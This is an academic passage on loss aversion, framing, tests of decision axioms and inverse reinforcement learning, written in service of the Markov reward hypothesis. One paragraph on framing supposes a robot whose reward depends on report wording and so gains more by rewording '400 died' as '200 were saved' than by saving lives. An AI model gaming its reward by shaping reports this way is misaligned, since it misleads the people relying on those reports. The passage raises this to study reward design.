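Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of the loss factor from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Earlier, smaller meta-analyses gave 1.31 for financial lotteries and between 1.49 and 1.73 for consumers' choice of brands (Healthcare Economist, 2024). The examples below use a factor of 2, which is close to the 2024 mean.

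If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, people who hate losing bets should also show a large gap between buying and selling prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested this in four surveys of 4,000 American adults, using lottery tickets so that both effects involved money. They found the endowment effect in every survey but little sign of a link to loss aversion on any of three measures. Buying prices also barely predicted selling prices. Some studies have found the link, including one in which Germans traded a physical object, so the question is still open.

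Chapman and colleagues mention an explanation that doesn't require loss aversion. Suppose a woman thinks a mug is worth somewhere between $3 and $6 to her but can't say where. If she is cautious, she won't sell it for less than $6 or pay more than $3. Her uncertainty is close to a failure of completeness, the first of the five axioms. A learner that inferred a strong dislike of losses from the gap between those prices would be wrong.

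### Why total wealth is the wrong outcome

Economists traditionally explained caution without a reference point. They assumed that people care about their total wealth and value an extra dollar less the richer they are. Matthew Rabin argued in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that these assumptions cannot explain why people turn down small bets.

Suppose a woman refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, whatever her wealth w. Then

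u(w + 110) − u(w) < u(w) − u(w − 100).

Write u′(w) for the value of one more dollar at wealth w. Since this value falls as she gets richer, each of the 110 dollars she might win is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 she might lose is worth at most u′(w − 100). So

110u′(w + 110) < 100u′(w − 100), or u′(w + 110) < (10/11)u′(w − 100).

These two levels of wealth are $210 apart, so every extra $210 cuts the value of a dollar by at least an eleventh, and the cuts compound. If a dollar is worth 1 to her now, the first $210 of a win is worth at most 210, the next at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even an infinite win is worth no more than 210 × 11 = 2,310. For losses, each further $210 is worth at least a tenth more than the one before, so losing $1,680, or eight blocks of $210, takes away at least 2,401. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum,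 however large. Rabin's tighter calculation brings the loss down to $1,000.

Hardly anybody is like that. Gelman (2005) notes that the result depends on the assumption that she refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth. But the range need not be enormous. If she would refuse it at every level from $1,700 below her present wealth to $21,000 above it, the same arithmetic implies that she would refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning $1 million.

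Giving up the independence axiom does not solve the problem by itself, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) derives similar results for theories without it. Adding a reference point does help. With the 1992 value function, the small bet is worth (62.6 − 129.5)/2, or about −33, so she refuses it, but she would still risk $1,000 for an even chance of winning more than about $2,513.

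Rabin's argument shows why the reward hypothesis needs a careful description of outcomes. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to histories, which record changes as well as final balances. If a designer rewards a machine only for its owner's bank balance, the reward will misrepresent the owner's attitude to either small bets or large ones. Rewarding changes in the balance avoids this, as long as the reference point behaves simply enough.

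### A reference point that moves at once

The simplest possibility is that the reference point is whatever a person holds now. Kahneman and colleagues found that students valued an object more as soon as they had it, and called this an "instant endowment effect".

Suppose getting a mug or a chocolate bar earns a reward of 1, and giving one up earns −2. A student who receives a mug and keeps it gets a total of 1. If she swaps it for chocolate, her total is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so she keeps it. A student who starts with chocolate also gets 1 for keeping it and 0 for swapping. A single reward thus reproduces what most people did in both of Knetsch's classes. It is a Markov reward if each transition shows what the student got and gave up, and with no discounting it satisfies all five axioms.

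If we look only at what the students take home, one class prefers mugs to chocolate and the other prefers chocolate to mugs. The contradiction goes away when the histories include which item each student was given. Loss aversion doesn't conflict with independence here either, because the expected reward of a risky trade is still an average weighted by the probabilities.

A machine with such a reward may behave oddly, though. Under the 1992 value function, $100 in one payment is worth 57.5, but two payments of $50 are worth 62.5 in total and a hundred payments of $1 are worth 100. The machine would therefore ask for its owner's salary in the smallest possible instalments, which she may not want.

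### A reference point that lags behind

Attachment may also take time to develop. Suppose that on the day a woman gets a mug, losing it only cancels the gain and counts as a loss of 1. By the next day she is used to having it, and losing it counts as a loss of 2. She can also pay a fee to keep the mug, which counts as a loss of 1.5 on either day.

Start from the moment she receives it, and write ℓ for losing the mug, p for paying the fee and w for waiting a day. Then

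- on the first day, u(ℓ) = −1 and u(p) = −1.5, so she lets the mug go;
- a day later, u(w·ℓ) = −2 and u(w·p) = −1.5, so she pays.

The wait has reversed her preference outright, so no value of γ(w) can satisfy the fifth axiom.

This is the same kind of failure as the drowned fern, with the same fix. If the state records what she is used to, "losing a new mug" and "losing a familiar mug" become different transitions, with rewards of −1 and −2, and the reward is Markov again. The designer still needs to know how fast the reference point moves. If the designer assumes it moves immediately, the machine will pay the fee on the first day, when its owner would rather have let the mug go.

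### A reference point made of expectations

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), Kőszegi and Rabin propose that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected, and that these expectations are rational. Under their model, a worker who expected a 10% raise and gets 5% feels a loss, even though her pay has gone up.

Someone who expects a lottery has no single reference point. The model compares each outcome she might get with each outcome she might have expected, and averages over all the pairs. Sarver (2024) writes this in his lecture notes as

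U(F|G) = ∫∫ u(c|r) dG(r) dF(c),

where F is the lottery she gets, G the lottery she expected, c an outcome and r a reference level. When she gets the lottery she expected, F and G are the same, and each probability is multiplied by another from the same lottery.

For a small example, let an outcome be worth its amount in dollars, plus the gain over the reference level, or minus twice the shortfall. Suppose the woman has a chance p of $100 and otherwise gets nothing, and has had time to get used to the idea. There are four cases:

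| She gets | She compares it with | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | p² | 100 |
| $100 | $0 | p(1 − p) | 200 |
| $0 | $100 | p(1 − p) | −200 |
| $0 | $0 | (1 − p)² | 0 |

The middle two rows cancel, and the lottery is worth 100p². An expected utility would have to be linear in p.

Her preferences violate independence. Given a choice between $70 for certain and an 80% chance of $100, she values the first at 70 and the second at 100 × 0.64 = 64, so she takes the $70. Mixing each option half and half with a certain $100 turns the first into an even chance of $70 or $100 and the second into a 90% chance of $100. The first mixture averages 85, but a quarter of the time she gets $30 more than the outcome she compares it with, and a quarter of the time $30 less. Losses count double, so the mixture is worth 85 + 7.5 − 15 = 77.5. The second is worth 100 × 0.81 = 81, so she now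 prefers it, although both options were mixed with the same thing in the same proportion.

The result depends on her expectations already matching her plan. If the offer is a surprise and she was expecting nothing, the certain $70 is worth 140 and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 = 160, so she gambles. With her expectations fixed, value is linear in the probabilities and independence holds. Kőszegi and Rabin develop this contrast between surprise and anticipated risks in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*.

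A larger state fixed the problem of the lagging reference point, and it could work here too if her expectations came from outside, since the state could then store them. But when she knows the plan, her expectations come from the plan itself. How bad it is to end up with nothing then depends on how likely she was to win, and what actually happened doesn't determine that likelihood. No reward that depends only on the history can therefore express her ranking of plans, which was also the difficulty with the variance penalty.

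The evidence is mixed on whether expectations set the reference point. In *Expectations as Endowments* (2010), the experimenters gave people an item and varied the probability that they would be allowed to trade it. People with a lower chance of being allowed to trade were more likely to keep the item when they had the choice, as the theory predicts. *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* (Heffetz and List, 2011) reports two laboratory experiments that found little sign that expectations mattered. So a designer can't yet tell from the mug experiments which of these repairs, if any, a person's loss aversion requires.

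### The same outcomes in different words

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

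The value function explains the direction of the change. When the outcomes are counted as gains, saving 200 lives is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option has the higher value. When they are counted as losses, 400 deaths are worth −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −418, so the gamble has the higher value.

The effect has held up in later studies. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples and found an effect in the same direction, about half the size of the original. The psychologist David Mandel had suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give the two questions different meanings. In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) used more precise wording and still found the effect.

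Framing differs from the endowment effect, though the two are easily confused because the same value function describes both. A student who sells her mug was first given it, and that is an event in her history. In the disease problem, only the wording differs between the two groups. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation on distributions over histories. "200 of the 600 will be saved" and "400 of the 600 will die" describe the same distribution, so it has one place in the ranking whichever wording is used. It therefore makes little sense to ask which axiom fails. There are two rankings, one for each wording, and someone has to decide which of them the reward should follow.

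One could try to keep both by treating the wording as part of the outcome. A robot observes the text of a report, so its reward can in principle depend on whether the report mentions lives saved or deaths. The axioms would then hold, but the robot would have a strong incentive to influence the wording. By the figures above, changing a report from "400 died" to "200 were saved" would raise its reward by more than 540, while saving the other 400 people would add only another 173.

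## Whether people stand by choices that break the axioms

A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept all these experimental results and still keep the axioms. Bowling and colleagues do so in a brief reply to the research on human irrationality. They point out that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. A chess player who blunders away her queen hasn't shown that she wanted to lose it. They add that their theorem assumes all goals can be rationally expressed.

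The distinction is sound, but it shows only that a choice that breaks an axiom could be a mistake. If a woman who gives Allais's pair of answers understands the conflict and keeps both, breaking independence seems to be part of what she wants, and the theorem's presumption is false for her. The reply therefore succeeds only if people reject their violations after thinking them over.

In Paris in 1952, the statistician Leonard Savage answered questions from Allais in a way that broke the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence and part of Savage's own theory of choice. After thinking it over, he changed his answers, and he later wrote, "I have corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

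In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested whether people would stand by choices that violate the independence axiom. Participants answered a version of Allais's questions, read an argument against the choices they had made, and answered again. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern afterwards. However, there were only 29 participants, and the money was imaginary.

### Letting a rule choose

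In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) designed a test in which nobody argued with the participants. They first showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, a set of rules about unknown lotteries. If a participant picked A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would pick A over C for her. She could let the rule make that last choice or make it herself. The result might determine her pay, so a participant who expected to want exceptions had a reason to refuse the rule.

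For each of six axioms, between 82% and 90% of participants let the axiom choose for them. To check that participants weren't agreeing to any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% accepted these reversed rules.

Participants then made 33 choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations. They broke the axioms they had accepted in 30% of cases and the ones they had declined in 24%, so wanting to follow an axiom did not help them follow it.

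Finally, each participant saw every conflict between her choices and the rules she had accepted. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. Across 468 conflicts with the real axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, gave up the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. With the reversed axioms, they were more likely to give up the rule (35%) than to change their choices (20%). Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they warn against generalizing.

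The average over six axioms can mislead, because only two of the six, transitivity and independence, appear in the Markov Reward Theorem. Participants treated these two very differently:

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
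| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, participants changed both or made changes that left a conflict. The online rows come from a second experiment with 500 people, in which 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its reverse. When their choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, they were no more willing to change those choices to fit independence than to fit its absurd reverse. Some of those who changed their choices to fit independence may just have been following a rule.

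Leaving a conflict unresolved isn't necessarily meaningful either, because participants may have been tired. In another version of the laboratory experiment, keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, so people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

### Which axioms people correct themselves to follow

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the laboratory data, accounting for many of the answers coming from the same people. They found that participants were clearly more willing to correct their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its reverse in only two of six cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A when only A and B are on offer.

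They then tested this second axiom on 451 people online. Of these participants, 78% accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its reverse, so many can't have been reading closely. On average, people who broke the axiom after accepting it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reverse. The original finding therefore holds for this axiom, though the effect is smaller. Anyone who chooses from a fixed ranking obeys the axiom, so the result suggests that some people want such a ranking. The result doesn't bear on the independence axiom that Allais attacked, which has a similar name.

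Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people seldom correct violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, or mixtures of lotteries may be so hard to think about that people don't recognize the violation even when they see it on a screen. Only the first explanation would defeat Bowling and colleagues' reply.

One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results makes the second explanation less convincing. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they gave up the axiom (36% vs. 17%). Those who scored above average were about as likely to change their choices as to give up the axiom (27% vs. 30%). If people rejected independence only because they hadn't thought hard enough, the higher scorers should have been more likely to change their choices to fit it. But this is only a correlation,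 and the higher scorers also left fewer conflicts unresolved.

Bayle and colleagues also point to newer experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with real money. In the first experiment, 147 students in Germany answered two Allais-type questions, and 60 of them broke the sure-thing principle. Those 60 then read Savage's argument, which persuaded 32 of them to obey it. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them then broke the principle. The number of violators barely changed, from 60 to 61. However, the violations had gone in both directions about equally often before the students read the arguments, and afterwards 50 of the 61 were in the direction Allais defended.

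Savage's argument thus persuaded just over half of the students who had violated independence, the most favourable result for the reply in any of these tests of the axiom. But 65 of the 147 students changed sides in one direction or the other. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since the students in Zurich also gave different answers to repeated questions without reading any arguments. Deference to the experimenter is less likely, because Kruse found in a separate experiment that people switched about as often when they saw both arguments. Many people seem to find each argument persuasive when they read it, and it is hard to call either of their answers a mistake.

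### The same test with the opposite result

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, kept the three stages of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and came to the opposite conclusion. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

They chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms. In this example, a single random draw decides what all three lotteries pay:

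| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out might choose Z over Y to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9. She might choose Y over X to avoid getting €5 instead of €14, and X over Z to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Her choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity, but she has a reason for each choice and might well stand by it. A reward could represent her choices only if the outcomes included what the rejected lottery would have paid.

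The main analysis covers 237 participants in Bonn and four axioms. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant eventually accepted the axiom and changed her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she still broke the axiom at the end and didn't want to follow it. Mistakes and intentional violations together made up a quarter of all cases. In most of the others (59%), the participant's choices never broke the axiom, and the rest were ambiguous.

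Several changes in the design could have produced the different result:

- There were no reversed axioms. A sensible rule may look more attractive next to an absurd one, and in Bonn only 61% of participants accepted the average axiom.
- The instructions called the axioms "choice assistants" rather than "decision rules", and did not tell participants that their choices were inconsistent.
- Participants reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict.
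- The display showed what each lottery would pay on the same draw, which made possible regrets easy to see.
- The analysis included people who had turned down the axiom at the start.

Herweg and colleagues tested the last two. They gave another 112 people the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which doesn't show what the lotteries pay on the same draw. Nobody broke the dominance axiom in this format, but for the other three axioms the intentional share remained between 71% and 87%. The display therefore doesn't explain the result. The choice of whom to count makes a large difference, as the intentional shares in the main analysis show:

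| Axiom | All participants | Only those who accepted the axiom at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Each study counts violations in a way that favours one answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom, so they could not observe anyone who rejected it from the start and then broke it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues include such people, but they count a participant as an intentional violator if she turns down an axiom, breaks it and then clicks through the last stage without changing anything. She counts as having made a mistake only if she changes her choices. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the participant gave the same answer about the axiom at the end as at the beginning, so some of those counted as intentional violators may have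 left their answers unchanged because they were tired.

The two experiments also tested partly different axioms. Herweg and colleagues did not test independence itself because it involves mixtures. Their consistency axiom requires people to treat lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities alike, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's requires people to give the same answer whenever they face the same choice. Both experiments tested dominance, which requires people to prefer one lottery to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some.

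Of the axioms both studies tested, branch independence is the closest to Allais's problem. It requires that if two lotteries pay the same prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with another in both lotteries does not change the preference. The two studies' results differ most on this axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected 55% of their violations and never gave up the axiom, while in Bonn only 40% of participants accepted it to begin with, and nearly all the classifiable violations were intentional. But Nielsen and Rehbeck observed only 22 violations, all from one question, so the Bonn result deserves more weight for this axiom.

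Herweg and colleagues cite several experiments since 1974 in which people saw their earlier choices again without having an axiom explained to them, and their second answers tended to be closer to expected utility. In one, by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, participants saw a simple and a compound version of the same choice side by side, and on average they revised their answers in the direction that independence requires. These results give the reply some support, although many violations remain after reflection.

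### Removing the risk but keeping the arithmetic

All these tests depend on people being able to recognize their own mistakes. Another approach is to look for the same pattern in a task that has a right answer. *Simplicity Equivalents* (Oprea 2022) does this with what Oprea calls deterministic mirrors. It is the working-paper version of experiments that appeared in a journal in 2024. If a lottery offers a 10% chance of $25, its mirror pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. Someone who values the mirror at $5 has made an error, whatever her attitude to risk.

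People who price real lotteries tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and to do the reverse with losses. Prospect theory explains this by assuming people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Oprea had the same participants value both lotteries and mirrors, and found this pattern 97% as strong in the mirrors, where there were no probabilities to distort. They also put more weight on the negative parts of a mirror than on the positive parts, even when they could not lose money. This apparent loss aversion was 66% as strong as in the lotteries.

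People who showed the patterns most strongly in lotteries also tended to show them in mirrors, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.65. More training and five times the pay made little difference. Oprea concludes that most of the behaviour occurs because combining several numbers into one value is difficult, so people use rough shortcuts. If he is right, a reward fitted to people's prices for lotteries would reproduce their shortcuts rather than their goals.

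### Removing the delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) applied the same idea to delayed money in *Complexity and Time*. In one task, participants stated the immediate payment they valued as much as, for example, $50 in 12 months. In the mirror of that task, they valued an immediate payment of $50 "shrunk" by 4% 12 times. The correct answer to the mirror task is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64.

Five hundred people did both tasks, and their answers to both looked hyperbolic. In the mirrors, they valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. Suppose a woman values $50 shrunk once at $42, when it is worth $48, and $50 shrunk 84 times at $10, when it is worth about $1.62. She appears to take off 16% in the first step but only about 2% a step over all 84. She doesn't have to wait for either payment, but if the steps were months, an economist would conclude that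 her impatience falls with delay.

Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to participants' answers to the mirrors and estimated a β of 0.85. An economist would normally read that estimate as strong evidence of present bias if it came from choices about real delays, but in the mirrors it comes entirely from errors. Participants' answers to the mirrors also predicted their answers about real delays, with a correlation of 0.34.

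Two other experiments gave similar evidence. Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how likely it was that they had not chosen what was best for them. Those who felt sure of their choices discounted almost exponentially, and most of the hyperbolic pattern came from those with doubts. In the second experiment, with 302 people, writing the payments or delays as algebraic expressions made choices more hyperbolic.

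These results weaken the evidence that the shape of a discount curve provides against the fifth axiom, but not the other evidence. Enke and colleagues found that complexity does not distort estimates of present bias when a study uses the same interval for the immediate and future choices, as Halevy's does. A participant who handles a six-month interval badly should do so in both questions, so a difference between her answers needs another explanation. Difficulty with compound discounting also probably doesn't explain why people order fruit and then take chocolate.

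### When people mistake the mirror for a lottery

A simpler possible explanation for Oprea's results is that some participants did not notice that the mirrors contain no risk. They would then value mirrors as if they were lotteries, so the patterns in the two tasks would match, and the people with the strongest patterns in one task would have the strongest in the other. This match would show that the instructions had confused them, but not whether their choices between real lotteries were mistakes. Oprea tried to prevent this confusion by describing the mirrors without mentioning probabilities.

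In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They focused on the common-ratio effect and people's reluctance to take small favourable bets. In some experiments they emphasised that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and in the main one they checked whether each participant understood each task. With both approaches, the two patterns were robust in the risky tasks but much weaker in the riskless ones when participants weren't confused. After further analysis, they attributed the remaining similarity to causes that don't imply any mistake in the risky choices.

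This is a serious objection to inferring mistakes from mirrors, but it doesn't fully settle the dispute. Bernheim and colleagues focused on patterns other than the probability weighting that Oprea measured, and confusion in their tasks doesn't prove that his participants were confused too. Their experiments also concern risk, so they don't show whether people mistook "shrunk 12 times" for a wait of 12 months.

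They also examined two other ways of detecting mistakes. One is to check whether people understand the facts of the decision. Misunderstandings did not explain the common-ratio effect, but the check missed many riskless choices that were objectively wrong, so it may miss errors in risky choices too. The other is to ask people how confident they are. By this measure, the absence of the common-ratio effect looked like a mistake, whereas the comparison with riskless tasks implied that the effect itself was one.

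Participants often reported low confidence because they were unsure whether a gamble would pay off, or because they liked two options almost equally. This also weakens the evidence from confidence reports about delayed payments, although Enke and colleagues asked more specifically about failing to choose the best option.

Bernheim and colleagues call a choice "improvable" rather than mistaken if someone with the same information and goals, but perfect powers of calculation, would choose differently. A person who uses a shortcut to save effort may be acting sensibly, yet a machine that can calculate with little effort could do better on her behalf. A designer needs Bowling and colleagues' distinction between goals and behaviour for such choices, but applying it too widely is dangerous. Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to label a sound choice improvable than to overlook a poor one,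 since the label can be used to justify overruling people.

### How far the reply succeeds

For choices under risk, the reply is most convincing about transitivity. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wanted to follow it and corrected themselves when they hadn't, though the Bonn experiment shows that some people will defend a cycle if they can justify it by regret. A designer would be wrong to assume that violations of independence are mistakes. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiments changed their choices after only about a third of these violations, and nearly half of Humphrey and Kruse's violators resisted a direct argument. The repeated choices in Zurich also showed that noise doesn't account for most violations there. Some people's goals therefore probably break independence, and no reward over the same outcomes can express those goals. The number of such people is uncertain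 because many participants left their conflicts unresolved.

Asking people to reflect on their choices is a less clear test when the choices are made at different times, because their judgment may depend on when they reflect. A woman can look at both of Allais's questions at once and decide which answer was wrong. But suppose she plans on Monday to work on Friday, then changes her mind when Friday comes. She may think on Monday that changing her mind would be a mistake, but think on Friday that the plan was the mistake.

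Humphrey and Meickmann used the method of opposing arguments to test stationarity, with results similar to those for the sure-thing principle. However, people who stand by a non-stationary preference do not challenge the reward hypothesis, because the preference can be represented by adding the time to the state. The nearest evidence on actual changes of plan comes from offers of commitment. Some of the grocery customers who ruled out further swaps may have done so because they no longer endorsed their earlier ones, but most of those who had swapped were willing to keep the option to swap again.

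Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Herweg and colleagues tested completeness or continuity. Nielsen and Rehbeck also note that their experiment can't identify indifference. Participants had to pick a lottery every time, even if they had no preference between the two, and that choice could later count as breaking an axiom. Participants who left such a conflict unresolved may have had no preference between the lotteries, so they weren't necessarily defending a preference or overlooking a mistake.

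## Inferring what a procrastinator wants

The participants in those experiments could read an axiom and reconsider, but a machine meant to help somebody often has only a record of what she did. Researchers call the task of inferring what she wants from that record inverse reinforcement learning. An inverse reinforcement learner looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour it observes, whereas an ordinary one is given a reward and looks for good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote an early paper on the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind, modelling how people and animals learn and building machines that behave well in a particular domain.

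If a machine only has to imitate someone, it doesn't matter much whether the inferred reward matches her real preferences. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the match is crucial when the aim is to learn what she wants.

### From choices to rewards

To get from behaviour to a reward, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces what she does. It could assume that she always takes the best action, but then it could not explain a single slip. Most work therefore assumes that she takes better actions more often:

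P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The constant β, which is unrelated to the β of present bias, measures how reliably she picks the better action. She chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the better action when β is very high. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. With only two actions, the log odds of her choosing one over the other equal β times the difference between their Q-values, so a learner that knows β can calculate that difference from how often she chooses each action.

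Suppose a woman has a report to write. An evening of work on it is worth −6 to her that evening and 10 the next day, while an evening of television is worth 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so when the evening comes, the next day's 10 counts as 5 and working is worth −6 + 5 = −1. If her noise constant is 1, she watches television on 73% of evenings.

A learner that assumes she is consistent, and that a day's delay makes no difference to her, would use the logarithm of the 73 to 27 odds in favor of television to infer that working is worth 1 less to her than television. Without discounting, working is worth 4 more. If the learner already had the correct value of −6 for the effort, it would estimate the benefit at 5 rather than 10. Another year of observations would only increase its confidence in the wrong answer, and an assistant that acted on the estimate would keep her evenings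 free for television.

Other errors in the behavioural model do less harm. A learner that assumed her noise constant was 2 rather than 1 would estimate the difference as −0.5 instead of −1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, a wrong noise level only rescales the reward. This leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, whereas the wrong discount in the example reversed it.

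The usual model also works when people only occasionally give in to temptation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result by Skalse and Abate that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers the right optimal behaviour only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. If the woman worked on 60% of evenings, the learner would underestimate the report's value but still rank it above television. It would get the ranking wrong if she watched television on most evenings.

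### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model might predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values. They therefore built a learner that includes models of naive and sophisticated agents as well as consistent ones.

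Their test case is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, which passes one of the doughnut shops, and she stops there to eat. This path is odd for a consistent person, because the other branch was closer if she wanted a doughnut, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café. Beth starts from the same place and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops.

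In the model, each meal has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant first and regrettable afterwards. The expected utility of action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from now, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The naive agent predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, while the sophisticated agent uses 0, because that moment will be the present when she gets there.

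Some invented numbers show how a learner can reason backwards from such paths. Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 a step later, and lunch at the café is worth nothing on arrival and 12 a step later. With k = 1 and no noise, the options look like this from the start:

| Destination | Steps away | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the short route | 5 | 12/7 = 1.71 |
| Café by the long route | 7 | 12/9 = 1.33 |
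| Nearer doughnut shop | 2 | 8/3 − 6/4 = 1.17 |
| Doughnut shop on the short route | 3 | 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.80 |

Alice is naive, so she sets out for the café by the short route. At the door of the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 8 − 3 = 5 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 12/4 = 3, so she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and foresees that she would go in too. For her, the short route leads to a doughnut worth 0.80, so she takes the long route.

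Now suppose a learner knows all of this about Alice except the value of lunch at the café. If lunch were worth less than about 8.2 to her, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more than 20, she would have walked past the doughnuts. She did neither, so lunch is worth between about 8.2 and 20 to her, compared with a total of 2 for the doughnut. A learner that assumed she was consistent would probably have concluded that she preferred the doughnut.

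Evans and colleagues' program starts with much less information. It weights many combinations of utilities, discount strength, noise, kind of agent, and beliefs about which places are open. Each combination's weight is its prior probability times the probability that such an agent would take the observed path. From Alice's path, Evans and colleagues inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive, and that if she was naive, she valued the café somewhat more than the doughnuts.

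In another test, the same agent ate doughnuts on two occasions and on a third took the long way round to the café. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. Without time inconsistency in its model, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three paths to 50 people, and 54% of them said she preferred the café. With so few judges, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split, so it only weakly supports the program's 0.59. But it suggests that people don't simply count choices, since a count would have favoured doughnuts.

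A separate group of 120 people first saw evidence that the agent liked the café, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two original paths. Without that evidence, people more often suggested a mistaken belief or a simple preference, such as that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the other one's doughnuts better. The program also scored these explanations higher, because temptation produces her path only for a narrow range of utilities. A single path therefore can't establish that somebody is a procrastinator. Agreement with human judges doesn't establish that the program is right either, since nobody knows what Alice wants, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

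### What unlimited data leave open

Evans and colleagues' program has to work out how the agent discounts. Suppose a learner already knows exactly how the woman with the report discounts and how noisy she is, and can watch her for as long as it likes. It still can't tell what the report is worth to her. Her choice each evening depends only on the effort plus half the benefit, so all three of these rewards put her in front of the television on 73% of evenings:

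| Effort tonight | Benefit tomorrow | Value of working, to her tonight | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 10 | −1 | 4 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −11 | 20 | −1 | 9 |

An assistant that plans without discounting would have her work under the first and third rewards and watch television under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this in the paper that contains the gym example. Under Boltzmann rationality, the choice probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between Q-values, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. For a naive agent, two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when

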